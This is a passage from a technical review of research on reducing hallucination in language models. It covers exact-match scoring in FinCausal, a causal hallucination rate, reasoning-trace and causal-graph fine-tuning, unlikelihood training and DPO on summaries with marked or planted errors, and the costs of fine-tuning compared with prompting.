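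| Fine-tuned model | English, exact match | English, similarity | Spanish, exact match | Spanish, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, English examples | 84.4 | 96.5 | 58.5 | 96.4 |
| Llama 8B, Spanish examples | 69.3 | 94.4 | 85.8 | 98.1 |
| Llama 8B, both | 74.2 | 95.4 | 84.0 | 97.8 |
| Llama 70B, both | 84.4 | 96.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 |

On the English test, the 8B model that learned only from English examples did as well as the 70B model that learned from both English and Spanish. Niess and colleagues combined the answers of several models and used GPT-4o to choose when the answers differed most. They came first in Spanish and second in English.

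### What exact match measures

Niess and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removes nearly all hallucinations, but exact match can't show that. These are four possible answers to the question about trading, all but the correct one invented for illustration:

| Answer | Exact match? | Supported by the passage? |
|---|---|---|
| legacy issues | Yes | Yes |
| due to legacy issues | No | Yes |
| The main reason is legacy issues. | No | Yes |
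| weak consumer demand | No | No |

An answer with two extra words scores zero, just as an invented cause does. If fine-tuning teaches a model to leave out "due to", the model's score rises even though its answers were already faithful to the text.

*Exploring the Effectiveness of Multilingual and Generative Large Language Models* (Al-Laith, 2025) gives detailed scores for prompting GPT-4o on the same competition's test questions. The solved examples in the prompts were chosen at random.

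| Solved examples in the prompt | English, exact match | English, similarity | Spanish, exact match | Spanish, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 77 | 0.2 | 82 |
| 2 | 38.7 | 92 | 34.1 | 92 |
| 4 | 50.5 | 93 | 42.5 | 94 |
| 8 | 51.5 | 94 | 48.7 | 94 |

Without examples, GPT-4o's answers exactly matched the reference for about 0.2% of questions. With two examples, that rose to nearly 40%. The examples showed GPT-4o that answers should be short and copied from the passage, but they can't have taught it to understand passages about other companies. With eight examples, its answers were almost as close in meaning to the references as those of the fine-tuned Llama models, though only half of GPT-4o's matched exactly.

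Models that can't invent words also sometimes fail exact match. Niess and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller model, to mark which words of the passage belong to the answer. It can only output words from the passage, yet its best exact-match score in English was 67.3%. For the 2026 competition, Niess and Kern built a newer model that only picks where the answer starts and ends. It scored 85.8%, according to the paper's abstract in *The 7th Financial Narrative Processing Workshop* (2026), so about one answer in seven failed without containing an invented word.

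Some of these failures probably come from unwritten conventions. Niess and colleagues had no annotation guidelines, so they couldn't know, for instance, whether an answer should include "in large part", and couldn't put such a rule in a prompt. A model may still learn the rule from 2,000 examples. Adding Spanish examples to the English ones lowered the 8B model's exact match in English by ten points but its similarity by only one. Its answers apparently kept their meaning but started or stopped in different places.

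### One model, prompted and fine-tuned

For 2026, FinCausal replaced both scores with a model judge that rates answers from 1 to 5. *Sheffield NLP at FinCausal 2026* (Alqarni, Stevenson and Laksito, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with and without fine-tuning. It reports exact match as well as the judge's ratings, which helps separate improvements in the form of the answers from improvements in their content.

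They fine-tuned on 3,200 examples from both languages. They also tried several ways of choosing solved examples for the prompt, such as picking training questions close in meaning to the new one. A stricter method also required the examples to match the new question's type, so a question about a cause came with other questions about causes.

| GPT-4.1-mini | English, exact match | English, judge | Spanish, exact match | Spanish, judge |
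|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no examples | 35.3% | 4.46 | 2.5% | 4.30 |
| Prompt, 10 random examples | 58.5% | 4.48 | 39.3% | 4.41 |
| Prompt, 10 similar examples | 58.8% | 4.58 | 50.8% | 4.50 |
| Prompt, 10 examples of the same type | 75.5% | 4.65 | 41.8% | 4.43 |
| Fine-tuned, no examples | 88.0% | 4.74 | 85.5% | 4.79 |
| Fine-tuned, 5 similar examples | 88.8% | 4.81 | 86.3% | 4.80 |

Ten random examples raised exact match in English by 23 points but raised the judge's rating by only 0.02, so nearly all of the gain in exact match came from changes in the form of the answers. In Spanish, the model with no examples exactly matched only 2.5% of the reference answers, yet the judge gave its answers an average rating of 4.30 out of 5.

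Fine-tuning also improved content. In English, the average rating without examples in the prompt was 0.54 points short of full marks before fine-tuning and 0.26 after, so training removed about half of the shortfall. The best prompt removed about a third. In Spanish, fine-tuning outperformed every prompt more clearly.

These comparisons are approximate because exact match comes from 400 development questions in each language, while the judge's ratings come from a separate test set. The ratings also cover adequacy, which isn't quite the same as faithfulness. A lenient judge could hide real differences, as one did in Yuan and Zhang's summaries.

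Much of the problem with form has a simpler solution. The answer must appear in the passage, so a program can search for it there and reject or trim anything that doesn't match. Jay and colleagues, also in *The 7th Financial Narrative Processing Workshop* volume, end a series of prompts with such a check. They report that the whole system, which first rephrases the question and refines several candidate answers, scores substantially higher on exact match than a plain prompt.

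An answer copied from a passage can still be unfaithful to it. One passage in Alqarni and colleagues' development set says that an investor called Legendary increased its stake in another company, "increasing the carrying value of its investment" to £4.3 million. When asked why Legendary had increased its stake, the fine-tuned model copied the words about the carrying value, presenting a result of the increase as its cause.

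### The causal hallucination rate

Small models often report causal links that a text doesn't support. Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, measured this by giving a model a text and two events from it, then asking whether the events are causally related. One text reports an earthquake "flattening seven villages and killing 10 people", and the model might have to judge whether the flattening and the killing are linked. Collapsing houses probably killed people, but the sentence doesn't state this, and careful readers could disagree about such a pair.

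Zhao and Yan define the causal hallucination rate (CHR) as a difference between two accuracies:

$$\mathrm{CHR} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{causal}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{non-causal}}$$

The rate is the percentage of causal pairs that the model gets right minus the percentage of non-causal pairs that it gets right. A model that always answers "yes" gets all the causal pairs right and all the non-causal pairs wrong, so its rate is 100. A negative rate means that the model tends to answer "no".

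Despite its name, the rate measures a bias rather than how often a model hallucinates. A model that answers by coin flip gets half of the causal pairs and half of the non-causal pairs right, so its rate is zero even though it wrongly labels half of the non-causal pairs as causal. The rate is therefore useful only alongside accuracy, just as a faithfulness score is useful only alongside the share of answerable questions that a model answers correctly.

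The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, both small enough to run on a phone. The main test used news sentences from the EventStoryLine dataset. Zhao and Yan report the rate and the mean of the two accuracies, which are enough to work out each accuracy.

| Condition | Qwen, CHR | Qwen, causal and non-causal pairs right | Llama, CHR | Llama, causal and non-causal pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
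| Plain prompt | 83.5 | 94.7%, 11.2% | 76.4 | 93.8%, 17.4% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 69.8 | 86.4%, 16.6% | 60.4 | 81.0%, 20.5% |
| Two solved examples | 69.6 | 90.1%, 20.5% | 58.4 | 75.6%, 17.2% |
| SFT on yes/no labels | 66.7 | 90.1%, 23.4% | 56.6 | 84.0%, 27.4% |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 23.4 | 68.2%, 44.8% | 17.1 | 64.1%, 46.9% |
| SFT on rewritten traces | 6.3 | 69.1%, 62.9% | 9.1 | 68.0%, 58.9% |

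(For Qwen with traces that nobody had rewritten, Zhao and Yan's table has a rate of 23.39 but their text has 30.39.)

Neither prompt had much effect. The two solved examples contained the same kind of reasoning as the training traces, but Qwen made little use of it. The chain-of-thought instruction may have added little because the prompt in Zhao and Yan's worked example already includes an instruction to explain before answering.

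SFT on yes/no labels also did little. This is surprising because over 80% of the pairs in the dataset are non-causal, so training on the labels should at least make a model answer "no" more often. Qwen still answered "yes" for 77% of the non-causal pairs. The training may hardly have applied if Qwen learned to output only a label and the test prompt then asked for an explanation first. A baseline trained in the same format as the test might have scored much higher.

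Training on reasoning traces greatly reduced the rate, but at first only by making the models say "yes" less often. Llama's mean accuracy was 55.6% with the plain prompt and 55.5% after SFT on the original traces, so it had become no better at telling causal pairs from non-causal ones. A warning prompt can similarly make a model more cautious without helping it understand the text. Rewriting the traces raised Llama's mean accuracy to 63.4% and Qwen's from 56.5% to 66.0%.

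Even the best version makes many mistakes. In a typical set of 100 pairs from the dataset, about 18 are causal. With the plain prompt, Qwen would correctly identify 17 of those and wrongly label another 73 pairs as causal. After training on rewritten traces, it would correctly identify 12 and wrongly label 30. Most of the causal links the trained model reports would still be false, and it would miss more of the real ones than it did with the plain prompt.

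The improvement carries over to other texts. On two other datasets, the same training raised Qwen's mean accuracy from 51.5% to 66.8% and from 52.5% to 64.9%. On longer passages where the two events were in different sentences, it rose from 59.8% to 69.9%. Zhao and Yan also added a false hint to each question, such as a statement that no causal relationship exists. The trained Qwen's accuracy on the main test fell only from 66.0% to 63.1%. Zhao and Yan didn't report the untrained model's accuracy with the same hints, so it's unclear how much training helped the model resist them.

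Prompting a larger model didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4 had a rate of 53.3 and a mean accuracy of 51.4%, barely better than guessing. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer model from 2025, had a higher mean accuracy of 58.8%, but its rate was 60.3. Both are surely better at understanding news sentences than a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the smaller model probably learned partly how the annotators separated causal from non-causal pairs, as with the unwritten conventions in FinCausal. Zhao and Yan didn't test a prompt that explained the annotators' criteria.

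### Rewriting the reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is a written explanation that ends in an answer. Zhao and Yan made their training data in four steps:

1. Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, writes two sample traces, one for a causal pair and one for a non-causal pair.
2. Llama 3.1 8B reads these samples and writes a trace for each training pair. Zhao and Yan keep only the traces that reach the correct answer.
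3. The small model that they are about to train rewrites each trace in its own words. If its version reaches the wrong answer, they keep the original.
4. They fine-tune the small model on these traces with LoRA.

In one test sentence, a lawyer argues that an actress should be allowed to stay at a treatment centre until a judge approves her placement. Before training, Qwen's answer was that the argument caused the approval. After training, its explanation was that the argument was only a request and that the text didn't show that it caused the approval.

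Longer traces worked better in preliminary tests on one split of the data. Training on traces that averaged 242 tokens reduced Qwen's rate from 84.6 to 59.8. Traces averaging 317 tokens reduced it to 34.7, and those averaging 482 tokens reduced it to 30.6. This contradicts earlier work, mostly on mathematics, which found that small models struggle to learn from long reasoning. Zhao and Yan attribute the improvement to fuller explanations of the text and more reasoning steps. However, Qwen2.5-7B generated the shortest traces and Llama 3.1 8B generated the others, so length wasn't the only difference.

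The usual explanation for why rewriting helps is that the SFT loss counts every token of the trace. If Llama 3.1 8B writes "is portrayed as a separate event" where Qwen would write "happens separately", training pushes Qwen to copy the phrasing as well as the judgment. Once Qwen has rewritten the trace, fewer of these style differences remain, so more of the training can go to the judgment, such as recognizing that "until" marks a time and not a cause.

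Zhao and Yan checked for this with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text. For a trace $z$ with $T$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(z_t \mid s, q, z_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 3 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. If rewriting brings the traces closer to the model's own style, perplexity should fall.

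Perplexity fell only from 3.23 to 3.18 for Qwen and from 3.99 to 3.65 for Llama. A drop of 0.05 seems far too small to explain Qwen's nine-point gain in accuracy. Zhao and Yan also propose that rewriting helps only when it doesn't raise perplexity. When they rewrote the medium-length traces, perplexity rose from 2.35 to 2.36 and Qwen's rate rose from 34.7 to 42.8, while a different rewriting prompt gave 2.34 and 33.8. Perplexity differences of 0.01 are weak support for a rule. Rewriting may help for another reason. For example, a small model might leave out steps it couldn't have followed anyway.

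The size of the final improvement in the rate is also uncertain. On the single split, training on long, rewritten traces left Qwen's rate at 24.4, while the average over five splits in the main test was 6.3. Positive and negative rates cancel out in an average, so a low average can hide a strong bias towards "yes" on some splits and "no" on others. Mean accuracy doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that rewriting worked.

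### Drawing a causal graph first

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out a causal graph, which lists the variables in a question and the arrows between them, before they reason. Their method, CDCR-SFT, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on answers that contain a graph, an explanation based on it, and a conclusion.

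In one training example, a husband's decision to set an alarm affects whether his wife sets it, and both decisions affect whether it rings. The question is whether the husband's action makes ringing more likely when his influence on his wife doesn't count. The target answer has arrows from husband to wife, from husband to alarm, and from wife to alarm. It then keeps the wife's behaviour as it would be if the husband did nothing, which means that she sets the alarm 74% of the time. The husband's action adds 33 percentage points to the chance of ringing when she doesn't set it and 32 when she does:

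$$0.26 \times 0.33 + 0.74 \times 0.32 \approx 0.32$$

The effect is positive, so the answer is "yes".

The questions came from CLADDER, a benchmark of causal puzzles that includes correct graphs and answers. DeepSeek-R1 turned these into explanations in ordinary language, and Li and colleagues kept 6,357 that reached the correct answer. They made four versions of each by shuffling the graph's parts, giving 25,368 examples, and mixed in 10,000 general instructions so that the models would keep their other skills.

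On CLADDER questions outside the training set, Llama 3.1 8B answered 95.3% correctly, compared with 72.9% for the best prompting method. To test hallucination, Li and colleagues used HaluEval, which has a correct and a hallucinated version of each dialogue reply, answer or summary. It tests whether a model can recognize hallucinations in existing text, so it doesn't show how often the model produces its own. These are the accuracies over 1,500 items:

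| Model | Best of five reasoning prompts | SFT on answers only | SFT with graphs and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 45.0% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.3% | 43.7% | 48.5% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 47.0% | 42.1% | 50.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 49.1% | 51.7% |

Li and colleagues describe this as a 10% improvement, and elsewhere as up to 11%. Llama gains 11.5 points over self-consistency, which takes the majority vote among several answers. But self-consistency was the worst of the five prompting methods for Llama, and the gain over the best one is only 3.2 points.

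Guessing should score about 50% when half the versions are hallucinated, so even the best result is not far above chance. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, all four trained models scored below 50%. The five baselines were all reasoning prompts, so the results don't show whether a plain prompt would have done as well as the training. CDCR-SFT clearly teaches models to solve puzzles like those in CLADDER, but the evidence that it reduces hallucination is weak.

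### What the training answers need to contain

The copying task and the causal tasks seem to need different training data. In FinCausal, the model has to learn to copy from the passage and where to start and stop. The answers show all of this, so about 2,000 bare answers were enough. In the causal tasks, a "yes" or "no" about two events doesn't show which words in the text justify it. The model can fit such labels by learning which events tend to go together, without reading more carefully. An explanation that "until" marks a time gives a reason that also applies to other texts.

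Li and colleagues' results for training only on answers fit this account. That training raised Llama's accuracy on CLADDER from 72.9% to 87.3%, so the model learned something from the answers. But on HaluEval, three of the four models trained this way scored below the best reasoning prompt. When graphs and explanations were added to the training, all four scored above it, though the DeepSeek model did so by only 0.2 points. A developer who tested only the task in the training data would have missed the decline on HaluEval.

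The comparison doesn't show that the graphs matter, because Li and colleagues removed the graphs and the explanations together and didn't test explanations alone. Training on DeepSeek-R1's ordinary reasoning might have worked just as well. It's also uncertain whether training on explanations would help with summaries, where chain-of-thought prompts brought no reliable gain.

Both teams checked explanations mainly by whether they reached the correct answer. With only two possible answers, faulty reasoning often passes this check. The check can also make the training data easier than the real task. In Zhao and Yan's data, the traces that passed covered about 84% of the causal training pairs but only 43% of the non-causal ones, because Llama 3.1 8B has the same bias towards "yes" as the models they wanted to correct. As a result, the non-causal pairs most likely to mislead a model were most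 often missing from its training data. Human annotators who mark the unsupported words in a text could catch errors this check misses, but their work costs far more.

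## Fine-tuning on summaries with marked errors

A language model can mark the unsupported words in a summary far more cheaply than a human annotator. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o check about 112,000 summaries, then trained four small models to avoid the errors it marked. The best method, unlikelihood training, made summaries more faithful than SFT on clean summaries did. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether a better prompt would have done as well.

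### How GPT-4o marked the summaries

The four models, Llama 3.2 1B, SmolLM2 1.7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also wrote the summaries. The documents came from two collections of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, and from SAMSum, a collection of short chats. The prompt already included an instruction to be "as consistent with the source text as possible".

GPT-4o read each document and summary, wrote out its reasoning, and listed the unfaithful spans of text. Its instructions included two solved examples. In one, the source reports a plane crash that killed 67 people, but the summary gives 76 deaths. The example answer marks only "76" in that clause. It also marks "the jet made an evasive maneuver", because investigators had not yet established that.

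GPT-4o found no errors in 64,219 summaries and at least one in 47,678. Llama 3.2 1B made errors in 64% of its CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 83% of its chat summaries, compared with 17% and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the flawed chat summaries, marked errors made up 43% of the 1B model's tokens and 23% of the 8B model's.

### Why clean summaries are not enough

In one chat, Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons for a birthday, and Robert asks her to text him the store's address. A model trained only on clean summaries wrote that Robert would help "by providing the address of the store".

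SFT on clean summaries does little to prevent this kind of error because it only raises the probability of the right words. Suppose that after "Robert agreed to help and", a model gives the correct word "requested" and the wrong word "provided" a probability of 0.4 each. If training raises "requested" to 0.6 and all other words shrink in proportion, "provided" falls to 0.27. It is still by far the most likely mistake, and the training data doesn't mark it as wrong.

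Like Zhao and Yan's filter for reasoning traces, keeping only clean summaries may also remove the hardest cases from the training data.

### Three ways to use the marks

Huang and colleagues compared three methods that learn from both clean and flawed summaries. The flawed summaries have weight $\epsilon$, which is between 0 and 1, and the clean ones have weight $1-\epsilon$. In the first two methods, the loss on a clean summary is the usual SFT loss times its weight. On a flawed summary, the loss includes only the set of marked tokens, $H$.

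Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the SFT loss on those tokens. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to marked token $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \epsilon \sum_{t \in H} \log p_t$$

Unlikelihood training instead rewards the model for giving probability to anything other than the marked token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}} = -\epsilon \sum_{t \in H} \log (1 - p_t)$$

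The table compares them for a single marked token, leaving out $\epsilon$. The "push" is how strongly training lowers the token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability.

| Probability of the marked token | Gradient ascent, loss | Gradient ascent, push | Unlikelihood, loss | Unlikelihood, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | −2.303 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
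| 0.001 | −6.908 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Unlikelihood training adds $-\log 0.1 = 2.303$ to the loss for a marked token with probability 0.9, about 22 times the $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$ it adds for one with probability 0.1. The penalty shrinks as the model learns to avoid the token. Gradient ascent instead pushes weakly against a wrong token that the model is very likely to write, and hardest against tokens that it already avoids.

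The gradient ascent loss can also fall without limit, so it can overwhelm what the model learns from clean summaries. Researchers who try to make models forget private or harmful text call this catastrophic collapse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a variant of DPO to prevent it, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes that method's stability to a lower bound on the loss. The unlikelihood loss also has a lower bound, at zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that SFT on good examples alone is stable for a similar reason.

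One weakness of unlikelihood training is that it penalizes every token in a marked span, including harmless ones such as "the" in "the jet made an evasive maneuver". It penalizes the most predictable tokens most heavily, and these may not be the ones that make the claim false.

Task vector negation works on the weights directly. One copy of the original model trains on clean summaries and another on flawed ones. The differences between their weights and the original weights are the task vectors $\tau_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $\tau_{\mathrm{flawed}}$. The final model adds part of the first and subtracts part of the second:

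$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta + (1-\epsilon)\,\tau_{\mathrm{clean}} - \epsilon\,\tau_{\mathrm{flawed}}$$

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and becomes 0.56 after training on clean summaries and 0.60 after training on flawed ones. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the combined weight is $0.50 + 0.7 \times 0.06 - 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.512$. A developer can try other values of $\epsilon$ without retraining. However, most of the text in a flawed news summary is correct, so the subtraction may also remove some of the model's ability to summarize.

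### Scores after training

Huang and colleagues trained each model with LoRA for one pass through the data and tested it on 2,819 new documents from the same three collections. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for gradient ascent, 0.5 for unlikelihood training and 0.3 for task vectors. Each cell in the table gives GPT-4o's rating for consistency with the source (1 to 5), then AlignScore (0 to 100), both averaged over the three collections.

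| Model | SFT on clean summaries | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood training | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.02, 85.8 | 4.03, 86.4 | 4.19, 89.2 | 3.95, 85.5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.15, 86.7 | 4.17, 87.1 | 4.34, 89.6 | 4.25, 88.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.52, 89.6 | 4.55, 90.3 | 4.68, 91.9 | 4.66, 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.63, 90.2 | 4.67, 90.9 | 4.75, 91.7 | 4.74, 92.9 |

Unlikelihood training beat SFT on both measures for every model and collection. It was also the least sensitive to $\epsilon$ and still helped at 0.7. Gradient ascent helped only slightly at 0.01, and at higher weights it could leave a model unable to write coherent text.

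Huang and colleagues say that all three methods improved every model, but task vector negation lowered GPT-4o's rating of the 1B model on all three collections. On the two larger models, it did about as well as unlikelihood training. Task vector negation, as they describe it, trains on whole flawed summaries, so it needs the marks only to sort summaries into clean and flawed. Knowing exactly which words were wrong may therefore matter less for larger models. Running unlikelihood training on whole flawed summaries would have tested this more directly.

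The experiment also doesn't include scores for the untrained models, so it's unclear whether SFT on clean summaries helped at all. It has no prompted baseline either, such as a stern warning or a request to extract sentences first. With a mild instruction to be consistent, the small models still had error rates of 17% to 83%, but the experiment didn't test whether a stronger prompt would lower them.

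GPT-4o both marked the training errors and rated the results, so some of the higher ratings may come from models learning to avoid what GPT-4o marks as errors. Unlikelihood training also raised AlignScore, which is independent of GPT-4o, by 1.5 to 3.4 points, so the gain is probably real but modest. A third measure, BARTScore, gave mixed results, and Huang and colleagues draw no conclusions from it.

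### TrueBrief's planted errors

A developer can create errors deliberately instead of looking for ones a model has made. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) did this in *TrueBrief* at the bank JPMorgan Chase to train small Qwen2.5 models with DPO. Small models suit a bank that can't send its documents to an outside provider.

DPO made Tulu-3 less faithful when its preference data weren't chosen for faithfulness, so the choice of pairs matters. Here the better output in each pair is the reference summary of a news article. Lakara and colleagues make the worse one from it in two steps:

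1. A program finds names, dates and other entities, and a language model replaces them with similar but false values.
2. Llama 3.1 8B paraphrases one or more sentences and adds details that have no basis in the source.

The first step creates contradictions and the second creates unsupported additions. For the 0.5B model, DPO with false entities alone gave a faithfulness score of 71, compared with 73 without planted errors. Adding one paraphrased sentence raised the score to 77, but paraphrasing half or more of the sentences brought it back to 71. Lakara and colleagues suggest that when the two summaries differ too much, the model learns the style of the better one instead of its faithfulness. Giving the model three bad summaries for each good one was also worse than giving it one.

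The next table shows how the gain depends on model size. Faithfulness is the percentage of statements in a summary that the source supports, according to GPT-4o. The second number is GPT-4o's completeness rating, from 1 to 5.

| Qwen2.5 model | Prompt only | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 72, 2.57 | 73, 2.54 | 77, 2.66 |
| 1.5B | 81, 3.22 | 84, 3.15 | 86, 3.20 |
| 3B | 91, 3.30 | 93, 3.52 | 93, 3.43 |
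| 7B | 95, 3.30 | 96, 3.79 | 96, 3.80 |

DPO's advantage over SFT disappears at 3B parameters and is uncertain at 0.5B. A more detailed version of the same results gives 74 for the prompt, 75 for SFT and 77 for DPO, with a standard deviation of 4 points for DPO. The differences between kinds of planted error are about as small, so they are weak evidence about data quality.

Unlike Huang and colleagues' study, this one has a prompted baseline, though the prompt is a generic request to summarize without opinions or interpretations. The baseline shows that model size mattered much more than training. The 1.5B model with only a prompt was more faithful than the 0.5B model after DPO. At 7B, SFT and DPO each raised faithfulness by one point, and training most clearly improved completeness.

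Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, found a similar pattern with pairs of summaries generated by the model being trained. They chose the better summary in each pair using SummaC and a measure of similarity to the source, and discarded pairs on which the two metrics disagreed. On XSum, DPO raised the AlignScore of BART, an older model with 0.4 billion parameters, from 61.9 to 86.6. The score rose only from 86.1 to 88.7 for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 82.5 to 83.2 for a 7B reasoning model.

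BART had the most room to improve, partly because it had been trained on XSum's reference summaries, some of which contain unsupported facts. The two newer models apparently started from their released versions, with only a generic prompt. Choosing the better summary with only one of the two measures sometimes made these models less faithful. With SummaC alone, for instance, Llama's score on XSum fell to 84.3 in one setting.

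### Errors in the marks

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check GPT-4o's marks. It is fairly good at deciding whether a text contains any error. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), GPT-4o with a chain-of-thought prompt had an F1 score of 74.5 at detecting hallucinations in RAGTruth, a set of model outputs with errors marked by people. Finding the exact words is harder. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, report these results for RAGTruth's summaries:

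| Model with chain-of-thought | Share of its marked text that people also marked | Share of people's marked text that it found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.4% | 34.4% |
| o3 | 40.7% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5 | 24.9% | 68.4% |

Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) notes that RAGTruth's original annotations omit many errors. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) found that GPT-5-mini at least partly marked 75% of the spans that people had marked across six kinds of task. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the spans that GPT-5-mini missed as not being errors.

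*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators but made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers. For translations, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that people agreed with each other on marked spans significantly better than models agreed with them.

GPT-4o itself seems prone to marking too many errors. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had people and models mark errors in short summaries of hotel descriptions. For the longer descriptions, GPT-4o marked 258 errors, while two sets of human annotations contained 176 and 154.

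If GPT-4o misses an error, the summary counts as clean and the model learns to imitate it. The model also learns to avoid reasonable inferences if GPT-4o marks them as errors. A GPT-4o judge may repeat the same mistakes when it rates the trained model, and model judges are generally lenient as well.

Planted errors avoid this problem because the developer knows where they are. But they may not resemble the errors that models make on their own, which is why Huang and colleagues didn't use them. Few models would change a name at random, but a typical mistake in summaries of chats is to confuse who gave an address with who asked for it. TrueBrief's paraphrasing step also tends to make the worse summary longer, so DPO may teach the model to write shorter summaries.

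### Shorter summaries and other documents

Huang and colleagues don't report the length or completeness of their summaries. In the balloon example, unlikelihood training corrected Robert's request for the address, but the new summary had 37 words instead of 45 and left out the reason Pam needed help (she had to shop, cook and clean). One example can't show a general tendency, but Ye and colleagues provide some evidence of one. When they used GPT-4o-mini to compare the overall quality of summaries, it usually chose those from before DPO. Its explanations suggested that the trained models left out details to reduce the risk of error. In TrueBrief, by contrast, completeness ratings for the two smallest models hardly changed after DPO.

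A model can also become more faithful by copying more. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) trained BART on four sets of summaries with different amounts of copying from the source, and the models trained on summaries with more copying scored higher for faithfulness. The paper proposes comparing each system with a control that copies just as much, and counting only the difference in faithfulness as a real gain. None of the three training studies made that comparison.

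Copying may not explain the whole gain. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), changing how the model chooses each word raised faithfulness by 30% and reduced rewording by only 7%. Some extra copying also may not matter to a user who just needs the facts.

All three studies tested their models on the same kinds of documents used in training, mainly news, chats and Reddit posts. Nobody knows whether the gains would carry over to contracts or patient records. Results for error detectors suggest caution. In Huang and Lane's tests, a detector fine-tuned on RAGTruth had an F1 score of 83.5 on RAGTruth's summaries but only 32.3 on FaithBench's. GPT-5-mini, with only a prompt, scored 54.1 and 38.7. The fine-tuned detector marked roughly as much text as people had marked in its training data, even where errors were more common. Writing summaries is a different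 task, but a fine-tuned summarizer could overfit its training data in the same way.

### What training costs compared with a prompt

Human annotation would be the largest expense. Schmidtová and colleagues spent almost £800 to have two people mark errors in each of 496 hotel summaries, or about £1.60 per summary. At that rate, annotating Huang and colleagues' 112,000 summaries would cost around £180,000. The annotations were also poor. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and 32 of the 60 marked spans that the researchers examined contained no error.

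Using three models to mark errors in the hotel summaries cost under $100 in total. Each model did two or three runs of about 500 examples, so the cost was at most about 3 cents per example. Marking 112,000 summaries at that price would cost less than $4,000, though longer documents would cost more.

Lakara and colleagues trained their models on eight Nvidia A10G graphics processors, which are modest by the standards of AI companies. Unlikelihood training needs a new run for each value of $\epsilon$ a developer wants to try, while task vector negation needs two runs in total.

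A fine-tuned model may not need a long prompt, but how much this saves depends on what the prompt contained. XSum's articles average 430 words and its summaries 23, so five example articles with summaries add about 3,000 tokens to each request, while a warning adds perhaps 40. The table assumes a hypothetical price of $0.50 per million input tokens and a total of $5,000 for annotation, training and testing.

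| What fine-tuning replaces | Tokens saved per summary | Savings per million summaries | Summaries needed to recover $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 40 | $20 | 250 million |
| Five solved examples | 3,000 | $1,500 | 3.3 million |

Saving the tokens in a warning is therefore almost never a good reason to fine-tune. Fine-tuning to replace solved examples could save money for a busy service, although many providers charge less for text repeated at the start of every prompt, which would delay the break-even point.

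Prompts are also easier to maintain, because they need only retesting when the base model changes. A fine-tuned system needs a new training run and may also need newly marked summaries, since the old marks may not match the errors that the new model makes. Even models of similar size can differ greatly in how often they make errors. GPT-4o found errors in 83% of Llama 3.2 1B's chat summaries and in 52% of SmolLM2 1.7B's.

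## Fine-tuning that increases hallucination

Fine-tuning can make a model hallucinate more. When a model answers questions without a source, the risk comes from training examples that contain facts new to the model. In summarization, a more likely cause is training on reference summaries that include details missing from the source document. In a test on hospital notes, a small model produced about twice as many hallucinations when it was fine-tuned on doctors' summaries as when it was only prompted.

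### Sorting facts into known and unknown

To study the effect of new facts, researchers first have to find out which facts a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this by repeatedly asking PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, the same questions, which were made from Wikidata.

For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different solved examples. With each prompt, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four groups.

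| Group | Likeliest answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right, but some random samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
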